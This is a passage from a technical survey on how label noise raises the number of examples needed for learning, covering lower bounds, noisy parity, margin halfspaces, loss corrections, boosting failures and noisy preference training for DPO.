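Dividing the bound d/(nρ) by ρ gives a bound on true error, d/(nρ²). Suppose d is 1,000, the labels are 51% accurate, so that ρ is 0.02, and the target true error is 0.05. The excess must then fall to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Ignoring constants, d/(nρ) reaches 0.001 at 50 million labels, which is also the number that d/(ερ²) gives with ε = 0.05.

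When n is below d/ρ², Massart and Nédélec's bound on the excess changes to order √(d/n), which doesn't depend on ρ. A learner who knows only that the best rule is in the class has the same rate, so with this few labels, a guarantee that the noise stays away from one half doesn't change the order of the worst-case error. One can't divide √(d/n) by ρ in the same way, because the bound covers every noise pattern with a label correlation of at least ρ, and the worst pattern for a small sample may be less noisy than the maximum allowed.

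### How close the upper and lower bounds come

Laird's upper bound and its successors grow as 1/ρ² when the noise rate is near one half, and so do the lower bounds. For a choice between two rules, the constants are also close. Minimum disagreement succeeds with 2 ln(1/δ)/(ερ²) examples, and by the overlap argument every method needs at least ln(1/(4δ(1−δ)))/(ερ²). The ratio of the first number to the second approaches two as δ gets smaller.

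The information argument gives a similarly strong lower bound. In the construction with rare inputs, with d = 1,000, ε = δ = 0.05 and labels that are 51% accurate, it shows that any learner needs at least 3.1 million examples. A majority vote needs about 7 million.

What remains is a logarithmic factor that depends on the class. Gentile and Helmbold show that for some classes the factor is real. They divide a line into k blocks and hide one short + interval in each, in one of about 1/(4ε) positions. The VC dimension is 2k, but naming a position takes about log(1/ε) bits, so the learner needs order d log(1/ε) bits in total. With clean labels the extra bits cost nothing, because a single + gives away the position. With noisy labels a + is usually a flipped −, and each example supplies only about ερ² bits. The requirement becomes

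order d log(1/ε) / (ερ²).

The same bound holds for upright rectangles and flat boundaries. If the noise rate is fixed above zero and the learner knows the distribution of inputs, the bound matches an upper bound based on Laird's analysis as ε goes to zero.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that whether the logarithmic factor is needed for a class depends on the class's star number. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one base rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input but agrees with it on the rest. For rules that put everything above a cutoff on the + side, the star number is 2, because moving the cutoff can change a single input only if it is the nearest one on its side. For intervals it is infinite, because however many inputs there are, a short enough interval can contain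 any one of them and no others. When the noise stays below a ceiling under one half, the best guaranteed excess error falls as 1/n if the star number is finite and as log(n)/n if it is infinite.

*Label Noise* (2024) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for a wider family of noise models and finds that minimum disagreement is nearly optimal there too, even though it treats noisy labels as if they were correct. A learner that models the noise explicitly can therefore do only slightly better in the worst case.

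### What the lower bounds leave open

All of these bounds are for the worst case. For a given d, some true rule and some distribution of inputs require that many labels, but a particular problem can require far fewer.

The number of labels needed is proportional to d, so a learner that can rule out most of the candidates beforehand, leaving a class with a tenth of the VC dimension, needs about a tenth of the labels. Sometimes the VC dimension overstates the difficulty. Flat boundaries in a million dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,000,001. But if every input has length at most 1 and lies at least a distance γ from the true boundary, the sample complexity for a fixed noise rate is of order 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithmic factors, as Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) report in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*. This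 bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and with γ = 0.1 the factor 1/γ² is only 100.

A favourable distribution of inputs can also help. Hanneke shows that the logarithmic factor disappears for flat boundaries through the origin when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve that spreads equally in all directions. The savings can be far larger when a few kinds of input dominate. Suppose ten of the 1,000 types at the customs post account for 90% of travellers. After 75,000 labels, each common type has about 6,750, enough for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time. The official is still nearly guessing about the other 990 types, but is right about 91% of travellers overall. If all types were equally common, the same accuracy would take around 4.4 million labels.

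None of this removes the factor 1/ρ². While the learner is choosing between two rules, it still has to tell two coins apart, using labels for inputs on which the rules differ. If the labeller's accuracy fell from 51% to 50.5%, the official with ten common types would need 300,000 labels instead of 75,000.

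## Do computationally efficient learners pay more than the square?

The counts so far ignore running time. Minimum disagreement has to find the best of all the candidate rules, and a customs official with 20 attributes already has 3.5 billion. Most classes that a computer can learn quickly from clean labels also have a fast learner for noisy ones. Its label count still grows as 1/ρ², but high accuracy takes more labels because the count grows with a higher power of 1/ε. Parity functions are the notable exception. For them, the label count of the standard fast method grows as a power of 1/ρ that increases with the size of the problem.

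### Finding the minimum is hard

Angluin and Laird prove that minimum disagreement is hard to compute even when each rule is a list of attributes that must all be present. Given labelled examples and a number c, it is NP-complete to decide whether any list contradicts at most c of the labels. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known.

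The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about labels. A town wants to post guards at road junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. Can c guards do it? To translate this, give each of the n junctions its own attribute and write down these examples:

- For each junction, one positive example that has every attribute except that junction's.
- For each street, n+1 identical negative examples that lack only the attributes of the two junctions at its ends.

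Each attribute in the list adds one disagreement, because it contradicts its junction's positive example. The list gets a street's negative examples right only if it includes the attribute of at least one end. Missing a street adds n+1 disagreements, more than including every attribute produces, so the best list covers every street. Its number of disagreements is the smallest number of guards needed to cover every street.

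Drawing random inputs and flipping their labels with a coin would not produce such a sample. Angluin and Laird stress that the theorem concerns only the strategy of minimizing disagreements. A learner needs a rule with low true error, which doesn't have to be the one with the fewest disagreements.

### Testing one clause at a time

Their own algorithm uses this freedom to learn k-CNF formulas, which are lists of clauses that must all hold, each with up to k alternatives, such as "nervous or carrying a large bag". With n attributes there are at most (2n+1)^k clauses, far fewer than the formulas they can form. When k is 1, the customs official has 40 conditions to test instead of 3.5 billion rules.

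To test a clause, the algorithm uses only the inputs that violate it. If the clause belongs to the true rule, all of these inputs are truly negative, so any + label among them is a mistake and the fraction labelled + is η. If a fraction q of the violating inputs are truly positive, the fraction labelled + is η + ρq, by the same arithmetic as for disagreement rates.

Suppose every smuggler is nervous and the noise rate is 0.45. Inspectors will then record 45% of calm travellers as smugglers. If half the travellers without a hat really are smugglers, inspectors will record 50% of that group as smugglers, so "wears a hat" can't be part of the rule.

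The full procedure has four steps:

1. Drop every clause that inputs hardly ever violate, since it makes little difference to the rule.
2. For each remaining clause, measure the fraction of violating inputs with a + label.
3. Estimate η as the lowest of these fractions, or as the overall fraction of − labels if that is lower. (The overall fraction covers the case where no clause of the true rule survives step 1. Nearly every input is then truly positive, so nearly every − label is a mistake.)
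4. Keep the clauses whose fraction is close to the estimate and discard those clearly above it.

Noise shrinks the gap in step 4 from q to ρq, so by Hoeffding's inequality the number of examples needed grows as 1/ρ², as it does for minimum disagreement. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k.

### Learning from averages

The clause test uses only averages over many labels. Kearns generalized this approach in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998). A statistical query is a request for the probability that a random, correctly labelled example has some property, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. A learner that uses only such answers can also learn from noisy labels, because noise distorts each average in a known way that the learner can undo.

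Take the query "what fraction of travellers are both nervous and smugglers?" Call the answer P. Suppose 30% of travellers are nervous, the noise rate is 0.45, and the records show that 14.5% of travellers are nervous and labelled as smugglers. These records include 55% of the nervous smugglers and 45% of the nervous innocents:

0.145 = 0.55P + 0.45(0.30 − P) = 0.135 + 0.1P.

So P is 0.10, and a third of nervous travellers are smugglers. The 0.1 multiplying P is ρ. Kearns shows that every query splits in this way into a part that does not depend on the label, which noise does not change, and a part that does, which noise multiplies by ρ.

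Dividing by ρ also magnifies any error in the measured average. To know P to within τ, the learner must measure the noisy average to within ρτ, which takes on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) examples. For a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives 4,600 examples with clean labels, 460,000 when 55% of labels are correct, and 11.5 million when 51% are. The learner can reuse one sample for many queries, and if the set of possible queries is finite, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the set's size.

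The correction requires an accurate value of η. Kearns tries a grid of guesses, runs the learner once for each, and keeps the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels. Neighboring guesses have to be within order τρ² of each other, so the number of runs also grows as 1/ρ², but the runs can all reuse the same measured averages.

Kearns found that the recipe covers practically every class with a known fast learner for clean labels. In each case, the noise contributes a factor of 1/ρ² to the number of examples needed. The rest of the increase depends on how small a tolerance the learner needs, and it can be considerable. One of Kearns's examples is a list of r required attributes drawn from n available ones. With clean labels, Haussler's method needs a number of examples that grows linearly in r. In Kearns's noise-tolerant version, the number grows as r³ in one stage and as 1/ε⁴ in another,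 although the dependence on n remains logarithmic.

### Parity functions

A parity function depends on a secret subset of an input's n bits. The label is + if an even number of those bits are 1, and − if the number is odd. Without label noise, the subset is easy to find. Adding two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a new input whose label is the product of the two original labels. The examples therefore act as simultaneous equations, and a learner can find the subset from about n of them by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns.

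Noisy labels still contain enough information to identify the correct parity. When all inputs are equally likely, two different parities disagree on exactly half of them, so the sharper bound for minimum disagreement gives 4 ln(2^n/δ)/ρ² labels. For 100 bits, 55% accuracy and δ = 0.05, that is about 29,000. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate parities, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

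Kearns proved that no learner can find parities efficiently from statistical queries, which return only averages. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so an average that would reveal one of them is almost useless for detecting the others.

The other option is to add noisy examples together, as Gaussian elimination does. The label of a sum is the product of the labels that went into it. Each of those has a correlation of ρ with the truth, and the flips are independent, so a sum of k examples has a label correlation of ρᵏ. Voting on such labels takes order ρ⁻²ᵏ of them. At 55% accuracy, where ρ is 0.1, the cost rises quickly:

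| Examples added (k) | Label correlation ρᵏ | Accuracy of the summed label | Order of votes needed, ρ⁻²ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 50.005% | 100 million |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 50.0000005% | 10¹⁶ |

At 75% accuracy, sums of eight would need about 65,000 votes. Halving ρ quadruples the number of examples needed to learn from single labels, but it multiplies the number of votes needed for sums of eight by 65,536. Plain Gaussian elimination on 100 bits typically adds together about 50 examples, which would take about 10¹⁰⁰ votes at 55% accuracy.

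Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, reduce the number of additions by collecting far more examples than the information bound requires. They cut each input into blocks of *b* bits. Many examples share the same last block, and adding two of those turns that block into zeros. Repeating this for every block but the first leaves inputs that are zero outside the first block. One of these is likely to be 1 followed by zeros, and its label is the first bit of the secret unless noise has flipped it. If there are *a* blocks, this input is the sum of 2^(*a*−1) original examples. The learner repeats the process with fresh examples until it can determine the bit by majority vote, then does the same for the other bits.

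Longer blocks mean fewer additions but rarer matches. For a 60-bit parity, the approximate number of examples needed to find the first bit, ignoring constants, is:

| Blocks | Examples per sum | At 75% accuracy | At 55% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 bits | 2 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 3 of 20 bits | 4 | 8 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 of 15 bits | 8 | 9 × 10⁹ | 10²¹ |

Three blocks are best at 75% accuracy and two at 55%. With more noise, the best choice uses fewer additions, which brings the method closer to waiting for the right input to appear by itself.

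For any fixed noise rate below one half, Blum and colleagues choose about ½ log₂ n blocks, so the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n). This is only a modest gain over the 2ⁿ time of exhaustive search, but it is enough to learn parities confined to the first log n × log log n bits in polynomial time. Statistical queries cannot learn this class efficiently, which shows that some classes beyond their reach can still be learned efficiently from noisy examples.

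Bshouty and Haddad (2024), in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, report that this running time is still the fastest known, and they describe the algorithm as handling only a constant noise rate. The original proof also lets the noise rate approach one half as n grows. The running time is polynomial in 2^(n/log n) and (1/ρ)^√n, so ρ can shrink to about 2^(−√n/log n) before the noise term dominates. Because the exponent on 1/ρ is of order √n, and so grows with n, Blum and colleagues say that their algorithm does not meet the usual definition of efficiency, which requires a running time polynomial in the closeness of η to one half.

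Later algorithms change the trade-offs but do not remove the difficulty. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* gives an algorithm that needs only slightly more than n examples, matching an earlier result of Lyubashevsky's, but its running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n). If only s of the n bits matter, exhaustive search takes about nˢ steps, and Bshouty and Haddad report that the known improvements take n^(cs) for some constant c below one. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal, 2015) describes one whose running time depends on the number of ways to choose s/2 bits from n, raised to the power 1 + 4η². This power approaches 2 as η nears one half, so most of the saving disappears. Newer algorithms based on fast matrix multiplication keep the exponent of n at about 0.8s for every fixed noise rate below one half.

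Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, though cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that it is. Some of the evidence for hardness concerns noise very close to one half. Brakerski, Lyubashevsky and colleagues show in *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing* that a fast algorithm for noisy parities with ρ as small as one over a polynomial in n would also solve every instance of a certain decoding problem. However, that problem is only mildly hard, because an algorithm can solve it in slightly more than polynomial time.

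Angluin and Laird ended their paper by asking whether any class is easy to learn without noise but infeasible to learn with a reasonable amount of noise. Parity is the natural candidate, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas (2026)* still lists a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parity with noise as an open problem.

### Flat boundaries with a margin

Fast algorithms exist for learning flat boundaries, and the extra examples they need amount to polynomial factors. Suppose every input has length 1 and lies at least a distance γ from the true boundary. With clean labels, the perceptron, a classic fast algorithm, learns from order 1/(γ²ε) examples, which is the best possible. Diakonikolas and colleagues tried to match this with random label noise but found evidence that no fast algorithm can.

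They measure error as excess disagreement with the noisy labels, which is ρ times the true error. In terms of true error ε, order 1/(ρ²γ²ε) examples are enough in principle, up to logarithmic factors. Their fast algorithm uses

order 1/(γ²ε) + η/(ρ²γ²ε²).

When the noise rate is near one half, the second term dominates. It has the same 1/ρ² factor as the bound for unlimited computation, but 1/ε² in place of 1/ε. If γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 51% of labels are correct, the bound for unlimited computation gives 5 million examples and the second term gives 49 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

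The extra 1/ε comes from how the algorithm uses its data to adjust its boundary repeatedly. Each adjustment is an average, over the examples, of the input multiplied by the difference between its label, written as ±1, and ρ times the current rule's prediction. At the true boundary the average label is ρ times the prediction, so the adjustment is zero apart from random variation. At a boundary with true error ε, the part of the adjustment that points towards the true boundary may be as small as ργε. The random variation is about 1/√N with N examples, so keeping it below ργε takes N of order 1/(ργε)².

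The adjustment is affected by random error in every input. Minimum disagreement avoids this because its comparison of two rules depends only on the inputs where they differ.

As the noise rate nears one half, the algorithm's running time grows as 1/ρ⁴, faster than the number of labels. The algorithm makes on the order of 1/(ρ²γ²ε²) adjustments and goes through the whole sample for each one.

The lower bound applies to statistical query methods and to the related low-degree polynomial tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues hide a boundary that has only a small fraction of inputs, of order ε, on its + side. The boundary can face any of a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. A learner must then either make a number of queries exponential in some power of 1/γ, or use a tolerance so small that simulating it takes order 1/(√γ ε²) examples. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal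 Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cite a stronger version, 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε). The first term exceeds the second only when ε is smaller than γ, so the evidence for a penalty concerns learners that need high accuracy relative to the margin.

The 2023 theorem fixes the noise rate at one third, so it does not directly cover noise near one half. But if we calculate the correlation between two of its hidden problems for a general noise rate η, it is proportional to ρ² when η is close to one half. The same construction should therefore give a lower bound with a factor of 1/ρ² for statistical query learners there as well.

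Diakonikolas and Zarifis also extend the fast algorithm to Massart noise, where the flip rate varies from input to input below a ceiling η. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin (2025)* likewise finds that this noise is no harder than random flips. The guarantee is only that the learned rule disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels, which is weak when η is close to one half. If η is 0.49, a rule that contradicts 49% of the labels satisfies the guarantee even when most of the labels are clean.

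### When one label is rare

The same penalty appears without a margin in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023), where the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all d directions and the rarer true label has probability p. The table gives both sets of bounds in terms of true error, omitting logarithmic factors, for noise near one half and p at least ε.

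| Inputs | Enough in principle | Fast algorithm | Lower bound for statistical queries, fixed noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin γ | 1/(ρ²γ²ε) | 1/(ρ²γ²ε²) | 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε) |
| Bell curve | d/(ρ²ε) | d/(ρ²ε) + d/(ρ²p²) | √d/p² |

If the two labels are equally common, p is one half and the number of examples the fast algorithm needs is of the best possible order. It needs more when p is small, and at p = ε it needs d/(ρ²ε²) examples.

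Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, attribute the difficulty to finding a rough initial direction. With clean labels, the rare examples all lie far out on one side, beyond the boundary, and their average shows which way the boundary faces. Random flips mix these examples with mislabelled ones. If 1% of inputs are truly negative and the noise rate is 0.45, only 1.2% of the examples labelled negative really are. The rest come from all over the majority side and are no help in finding the direction. Once a learner has the rough direction, it can refine the boundary without the penalty.

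Mazumdar and colleagues therefore get the direction from a different labeller, which makes most of its mistakes near the boundary and fewer further away. It can be close to guessing on borderline inputs, but mistakes that near the boundary still pull the average in the right direction. A fast algorithm can learn from order d/p of these labels followed by order d/ε + 1/ε² randomly flipped ones. The second bound treats the noise rate as a constant, so it doesn't show how the number of labels needed grows as that rate approaches one half.

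## Which training losses reach the bound, and which fail?

In practice, few people train a classifier by any of the methods described so far. A logistic regression or a neural network gives each input a score t, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps to reduce a smooth loss ℓ(t, y). The loss is high when the score has the wrong sign for the label y. (The number of disagreements won't do as a loss, because a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no direction to move in.)

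Training of this kind can also succeed with order 1/ρ² times as many labels as clean data would need. But it can fail if the model is too limited, because common losses can then lead to a bad rule however many labels there are. It can also fail if the model is too flexible, because the model then fits the flipped labels.

### What flips do to a gradient

The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yt)). Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, split it into two parts:

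ln(1 + e^(−yt)) = E(t) − yt/2.

E(t) is the average of the loss over the two possible labels, so it doesn't depend on the example's label. The squared loss and several others also split into a label-free part and a part proportional to the label.

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the input's features x, so the gradient of the second part is −yx/2. The labels therefore affect training only through the average of yx, the label times the input.

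Random flips reverse the sign of yx with probability η. This multiplies its average by ρ = 1 − 2η but doesn't change its length, so its spread stays about the same. For example, if a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the true label 75% of the time, the average of yx is 0.5 with clean labels. When only 51% of labels are correct, the average is 0.01, and the random error in a mean of n such products is about 1/√n. Making the average twice as large as the random error takes about 12 clean labels or 40,000 noisy ones.

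Training on small batches doesn't change this total. In a batch of 100 labels, the random error is ten times the signal, but over many small steps on fresh batches, the signal accumulates faster than the error. Reusing the same labels doesn't have this effect, because the same labels are flipped each time.

### Correcting the loss

A learner that knows η can undo the shrinkage. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), replace the loss with

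[(1−η)ℓ(t, ỹ) − ηℓ(t, −ỹ)] / (1−2η),

where ỹ is the given label. To check that this works, suppose the true label is y. The given label is y with probability 1−η and −y with probability η, so the corrected loss averages

{(1−η)[(1−η)ℓ(t, y) − ηℓ(t, −y)] + η[(1−η)ℓ(t, −y) − ηℓ(t, y)]} / (1−2η).

The two ℓ(t, −y) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(t, y) multiplied by the factor [(1−η)² − η²]/(1−2η), which equals 1. The average therefore equals the loss that the true label would have given.

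For the logistic loss, the correction simplifies to E(t) − ỹt/(2ρ). It leaves the label-free part alone and multiplies the label part by 1/ρ.

The drawback is a much wider range of loss values. At 51% accuracy, the formula multiplies one loss by 25.5 and the other by −24.5. If the true label is + and the score is 2, the clean logistic loss is 0.13. The corrected loss is −48.9 when the given label is right and 51.1 when it is flipped. Over the random label flips, the corrected loss averages 0.13, but its standard deviation is about 50, so it takes 250,000 labels to reduce the random error to 0.1. The standard deviation grows as 1/ρ, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/ρ². Multiplying the loss by ρ would keep the values small but also shrink the differences in loss between good and bad rules.

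Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same dependence. For linear rules with bounded weights, the trained rule's clean loss exceeds the best possible by at most order 1/(ρ√n).

The correction also works when positive and negative labels have different flip rates. The denominator is then one minus the sum of the two rates. In practice, the correction makes the most difference when the rates differ. Patrini and colleagues compared plain and corrected training on eight small datasets. When 20% of both kinds of label were flipped, the correction changed the test error by at most four percentage points. When 20% of negative labels and 49% of positive labels were flipped, plain training had test errors between 17% and 59%, and the correction lowered them by up to 29 points, though it made no difference on one dataset.

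### When the assumed noise rate is slightly wrong

Suppose the learner assumes a label correlation of ρ′ when the real one is ρ. The corrected logistic loss then averages

E(t) − (ρ/ρ′) × yt/2,

so the label part is too large or too small by a factor of ρ/ρ′. If η is really 0.49, assuming 0.48 halves the label part and assuming 0.495 doubles it. Assuming 0.505 reverses its sign, and the learner is trained to give the opposite of the true label. If η were 0.1, an error of half a percentage point would change the label part by only about 1%.

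Overestimating η is worse than underestimating it. An underestimate makes the label part too small, but the average loss for each input is still lowest at a score with the right sign. If η is overestimated, the label part is too large and falls faster than E(t) rises as the score grows, so training can reduce the loss indefinitely by making scores larger. The search described earlier finds an upper bound on η, so it errs toward overestimating.

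Natarajan and colleagues treat the noise rates as settings and tune them by cross-validation, comparing several values on held-out data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know these rates as the bottleneck in applying such methods.

### Losses that need no correction

With the squared loss, (t − y)², the best score for an input is the average of its labels. If the true label c(x) is +1 or −1, noise shrinks that average from c(x) to ρc(x). When 51% of the labels are correct, the best score is ±0.02 instead of ±1, but its sign is still right. A model flexible enough to fit the average label at every input can therefore be trained without a noise correction or the value of η. Distinguishing 0.02 from −0.02 again takes on the order of 1/ρ² labels.

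*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) proves a similar result for linear models. With unlimited data, the least-squares weights from noisy labels are ρ times the weights from clean labels, so both give the same classifier.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, show that if the model can represent any function at all, the logistic loss works without correction too, as does any other loss whose best score always has the right sign. But a richer class of models needs more examples, as the factor d in the earlier bounds reflects.

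These results rely on every input having the same flip rate. If the rate varies, least squares weights each input in proportion to its own value of 1−2η, and Manwani and Sastry give an example in which this changes the classifier. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian, 2020) cites a proof that minimizing a convex loss can then fail even when the learner knows every input's flip rate.

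### Four examples that defeat boosting

The logistic loss's guarantee fails when the model is linear. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. Popular versions choose the weights to minimize a convex potential, a smooth convex function of yt that falls towards zero as yt grows. AdaBoost uses an exponential function, and LogitBoost uses the logistic loss.

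For every convex potential and every noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, but on which the vote that minimizes the potential gets half the examples wrong. The proof uses the exact average over the noise, so collecting more labels doesn't help.

The dataset has four examples with two features each. All four are truly positive, and γ is a small number:

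- one example at (1, 0)
- one example at (γ, 5γ)
- two examples at (γ, −γ)

The score is *a* times the first feature plus *b* times the second. Any positive *a* with *b* = 0 classifies all four examples correctly. With clean labels, increasing *a* reduces the loss on every example.

With a noise rate of 0.1, the example at (1, 0) is labelled negative a tenth of the time, and a large score then produces a large logistic loss. The expected loss on this example alone is smallest at *a* = ln 9, or about 2.2. But with γ = 0.01, the first feature then adds only about 0.02 to the other scores, and the loss would be lower if they were much higher. Increasing *b* raises the score at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the scores at (γ, −γ). The total loss is smallest at about *a* = 2.3 and *b* = 19, where the two examples at (γ, −γ) have a score of −0.17 and are misclassified.

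Long and Servedio also prove that stopping training early does not prevent boosting from failing. Limiting the total weight doesn't either, because the error can then be arbitrarily close to one half on other datasets.

The squared loss does no better on these four examples. With clean labels, least squares gives weights of about 1 and 11 and misclassifies the same two examples. Manwani and Sastry's theorem still holds, because noise doesn't change the classifier, but the classifier is inaccurate even without noise.

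As the noise nears one half, the logistic loss behaves in the same way. The best scores become small, and for small scores E(t) is approximately ln 2 + t²/8, so the loss is approximately the squared loss (t − 2ỹ)²/8 plus a constant. For a linear model and nearly random labels, logistic regression therefore gives almost the same classifier as least squares would give with clean labels, and its success depends on how good that classifier is.

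van Rooyen and colleagues tried to escape the 2010 result with the "unhinged" loss, 1 − yt. Its values for the two labels always add up to 2, so correcting it for noise only rescales and shifts it. They prove that, apart from such changes, it is the only convex loss for which random flips never change the ranking of any two models. It is not a convex potential because it can fall below zero. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with a dataset of three points on which minimizing this loss misclassifies half the data even when the labels are clean, although a linear rule could classify them all correctly. They add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

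Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the original failure to the linear model rather than to the loss or the algorithm. The four examples support this, because a more flexible model could give each of them a modest positive score, but the linear model can raise one small score only by lowering two others.

Correcting the loss also fixes the problem in this example, if η is known and there are enough labels. The corrected loss then has the same average as the logistic loss on clean labels, which a linear model can bring close to zero only by classifying all four examples correctly.

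### Fitting every label

A model can also be too flexible. The nearest-neighbour rule, an extreme case, gives each new input the recorded label of the closest training example. With a large enough training set, the two nearly always have the same true label, but the recorded label is flipped with probability η. The rule's true error is therefore about η, however many examples it stores. That may be tolerable when 5% of labels are wrong, but when only 51% of labels are correct, the rule is wrong about 49% of the time.

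Taking a vote among many nearby inputs fixes this if they all have the same true label as the new one, just as it did within each type of traveller. At 51% accuracy, the vote needs thousands of neighbours to be reliable. A model has to pool the labels of many inputs in some such way to learn from nearly random labels. (Fitting every training label doesn't always rule this out. Some models fit the flipped labels with spikes so narrow that new inputs seldom land on them.)

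Correcting the loss doesn't prevent memorization and can make it worse. The plain logistic loss on a single example can't go below zero, but the corrected loss falls without limit as the score moves further toward the given label, even if that label is wrong. When 51% of labels are correct, the corrected loss is −48.9 at a score of 2 in the direction of the given label. A network that can fit each example separately can therefore keep reducing its training loss by moving the scores of mislabeled examples further toward their wrong labels.

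*Label Noise* argues for ignoring the noise but restricting the model. It guarantees that, under random flips, minimizing disagreement with the noisy labels gives an excess error of at most order (1/ρ)√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing η. This bound is useful only if d is small compared with nρ². The paper therefore proposes computing features without the noisy labels, then training a simple linear classifier on those features as if the labels were clean, so that d is only about the number of features.

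The paper tests this on photographs in ten categories. A standard image network trained from scratch on the noisy labels overfitted, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased. A linear classifier using features from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images, classified 95.7% of test images correctly after training on human labels, 40% of which were wrong. Random guesses among ten categories are wrong 90% of the time, so labels with 40% errors are far from chance. For two categories, the paper's evidence is a simulation in which logistic regression on two clouds of points stayed close to the best possible accuracy until the noise rate approached one half.

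### Noisy preferences

Developers also train language models on preferences, which annotators give by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on these choices with the logistic loss. The score t is proportional to the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the rise in the rejected answer's. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of t, so a preference recorded the wrong way round is a flipped label.

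*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies Natarajan and colleagues' correction to this loss. The paper analyses a simplified language model that scores answers by a weighted sum of d features. After training on n comparisons, the model's average reward falls short of the best possible by order (1/ρ)√(d/n). Robust DPO therefore needs about 1/ρ² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO does with clean ones. The result assumes that the flip rate is known and that the answers in the data vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.

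The correction matters more in DPO than in classification, where only the sign of the score counts, because the size of a DPO score determines how far the model moves towards the preferred answers. The table shows the score that minimizes each loss's average when one answer in a pair is always truly preferred. Conservative DPO, a common heuristic, uses (1−η)ℓ(t, ỹ) + ηℓ(t, −ỹ), with a plus sign where the correction has a minus.

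| Loss | Multiplier on the label part, after flips | Best score at 60% accuracy | Best score at 51% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | ρ | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Conservative DPO | ρ² | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| Robust DPO | 1 | no upper limit | no upper limit |

Flips have already shrunk the label part by ρ, and conservative DPO shrinks it by ρ again.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the three losses by training a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them reversed. A separate sentiment model rated the reviews. After 1,000 training steps, the average rating was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched ordinary DPO trained on clean comparisons. By the 1/ρ² rule, 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 400 clean ones at this flip rate, and to four at a flip rate of 49%.

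## Does the rule hold when neural networks are trained on noisy labels or rewards?

Neural networks can learn from labels that are barely better than chance, and an experiment on handwritten digits gives an exponent close to 2. The evidence from language models is less direct. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, using an automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong. Random errors in the marks usually slow learning, and learning usually stops when the marks carry no information. But the experiments below vary the noise while keeping the amount of training fixed, so they can't measure an exponent.

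### Digits with a hundred random labels each

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) mixed correctly labelled images with images labelled at random from all the classes. With α random labels for every correct one, a fraction 1/(1+α) of the labels are certain to be right and the rest are random. This matches the equivalent labeller from the start of the report, with ρ = 1/(1+α).

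On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly when α was 100, although only about 11% of its training labels were correct. Guessing would get 10% of labels right. A single-layer network classified only 40% of test images correctly.

The number of labels needed rose steeply with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when α was 10, and 10,000 when α was 50. Including the random labels, the totals were 22,000 and 510,000. The total therefore rose 23-fold while 1/ρ rose 4.6-fold, from 11 to 51, which means the total grew as 1/ρ raised to a power of about 2.05.

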